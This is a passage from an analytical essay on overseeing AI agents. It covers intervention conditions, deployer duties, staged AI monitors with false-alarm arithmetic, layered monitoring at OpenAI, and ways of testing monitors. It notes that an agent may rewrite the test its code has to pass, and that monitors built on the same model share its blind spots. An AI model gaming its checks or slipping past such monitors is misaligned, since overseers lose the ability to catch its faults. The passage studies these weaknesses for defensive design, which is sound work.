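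Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. They criticise companies for providing pause buttons and approval requests without meeting these conditions. They argue that builders of agents should let people trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it, offer controls with clear guidance on how to use them, and show each user information suited to the task and their expertise. For the dental software, a programmer could click on a changed line to see which bug report and test led to it.

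They give other duties to the organisations that deploy agents. Before adopting an agent, a deployer should secure access to its records and the right to an independent review. The deployer should also decide what counts as an incident, and who may halt the agents, withdraw their passwords or order them to repeat the work. Overseers need time and training, and teams and the whole organisation need their own review procedures, so that oversight doesn't depend on whoever is at the screen.

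These duties are sensible, and they put responsibility on the people who can change the system. But the evidence comes from a few cases in one laboratory, and it doesn't show how often agents fail or which duties help most. Passi and Singh also argue that human oversight will always be necessary because failure is normal in such systems. Their reason shows that something has to catch the failures, but not that it must always be a person. For example, a program could check that every fly contributed to the average, once a biologist had explained why that matters.

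### AI monitors that pass cases to people

An AI monitor reads the agents' actions, and often their written reasoning, and passes only suspicious cases to a person. In a simple version, the orchestrator does this job. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), an agent that cannot determine what the user wants sends a question to the orchestrator, which decides whether to involve a person. The orchestrator can also request a review if costs rise or the agents behave unusually.

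Monitors usually work in stages because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose two of the dental company's 20,000 daily actions are harmful. A fast monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 202 cases a day, and only about two would be real. People who looked at 100 false alarms for every real one would soon stop looking carefully. A slower and more expensive second monitor could check those 202 cases first. If it passed on 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false alarms, people would get about six cases a day, and one or two would be real. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about three hours a day, compared with 55 hours for approving every action. Over ten days, the two stages would miss about four of the 20 harmful actions.

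OpenAI monitors its models in stages like these, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to AI investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was widely using layered automated monitoring on its own agents, with people responding to the cases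 it raised.

This arrangement takes less of people's attention but requires more of their expertise. The six cases a day are the ones that two monitors couldn't dismiss, so they will tend to be difficult. People also see only what the monitors pass on, so a day with few cases may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed something.

### Who supervises the monitor?

An AI monitor can fail too, so it seems to need a supervisor of its own. Ashby's argument led to the same regress, with organisers instead of supervisors. The Singapore Consensus raises this problem for AI companies, whose staff may struggle to verify an oversight system that consists largely of AI.

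A monitor may also share the blind spots of the agents it watches. Most of Arizona keeps the same time all year, while nearly every other state changes its clocks. An agent that overlooks this might write code that moves every appointment in Phoenix by an hour in March, and a monitor that runs on the same model may overlook it too and approve the code. If one change in 100 is faulty and the monitor misses one fault in ten, one faulty change gets through in every 1,000. If it misses six in ten because its own model tends to make the same mistakes, six get through. Zhu and Cai warn against using the acting model as the only judge for this reason, and add that it has an incentive to justify what it has done. An agent may also interfere with the check, for example by rewriting the test its code has to pass.

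One reply is that a monitor can be much simpler than the agents, because it only has to detect certain kinds of bad behaviour, not write good software. Ordinary programs can detect some of these without AI and without relying on the agent's account of its work. One program can check whether a change affects the code that handles patients' records. Another can compute a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, to confirm that the version released is the one a person approved.

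The company can also make the monitor more independent by using another developer's model and running it on separate computers with passwords the agents can't reach. Two developers' models may still share mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text, but they should share fewer mistakes than two copies of one model would. Zhu and Cai want a checker to receive the evidence it needs to challenge the agent without adopting all the agent's assumptions. Here the monitor might get the code and the list of clinics, but not the agent's explanation of why the code is correct.

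Finally, people can test the monitor without reviewing everything it reviews. The dental company could plant 200 harmful changes among ordinary ones and count how many the monitor catches. OpenAI tests its own monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. If the company knows how often the monitor fails, it doesn't need a second monitor to check the first and a third to check the second. It can decide whether the failure rate is acceptable, and repeat the test whenever it changes the agents or the monitor.

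This answers the regress better than it answers the worry about blind spots. People can plant only the faults they think of, so if nobody in the company remembers Arizona, the test won't include it. A simple monitor may also recognise a forbidden action but be unable to judge whether a new database design is sound. For that the company needs either a monitor about as capable as its agents, whose failures are harder to predict, or an engineer with time to study the design before the agents build it.
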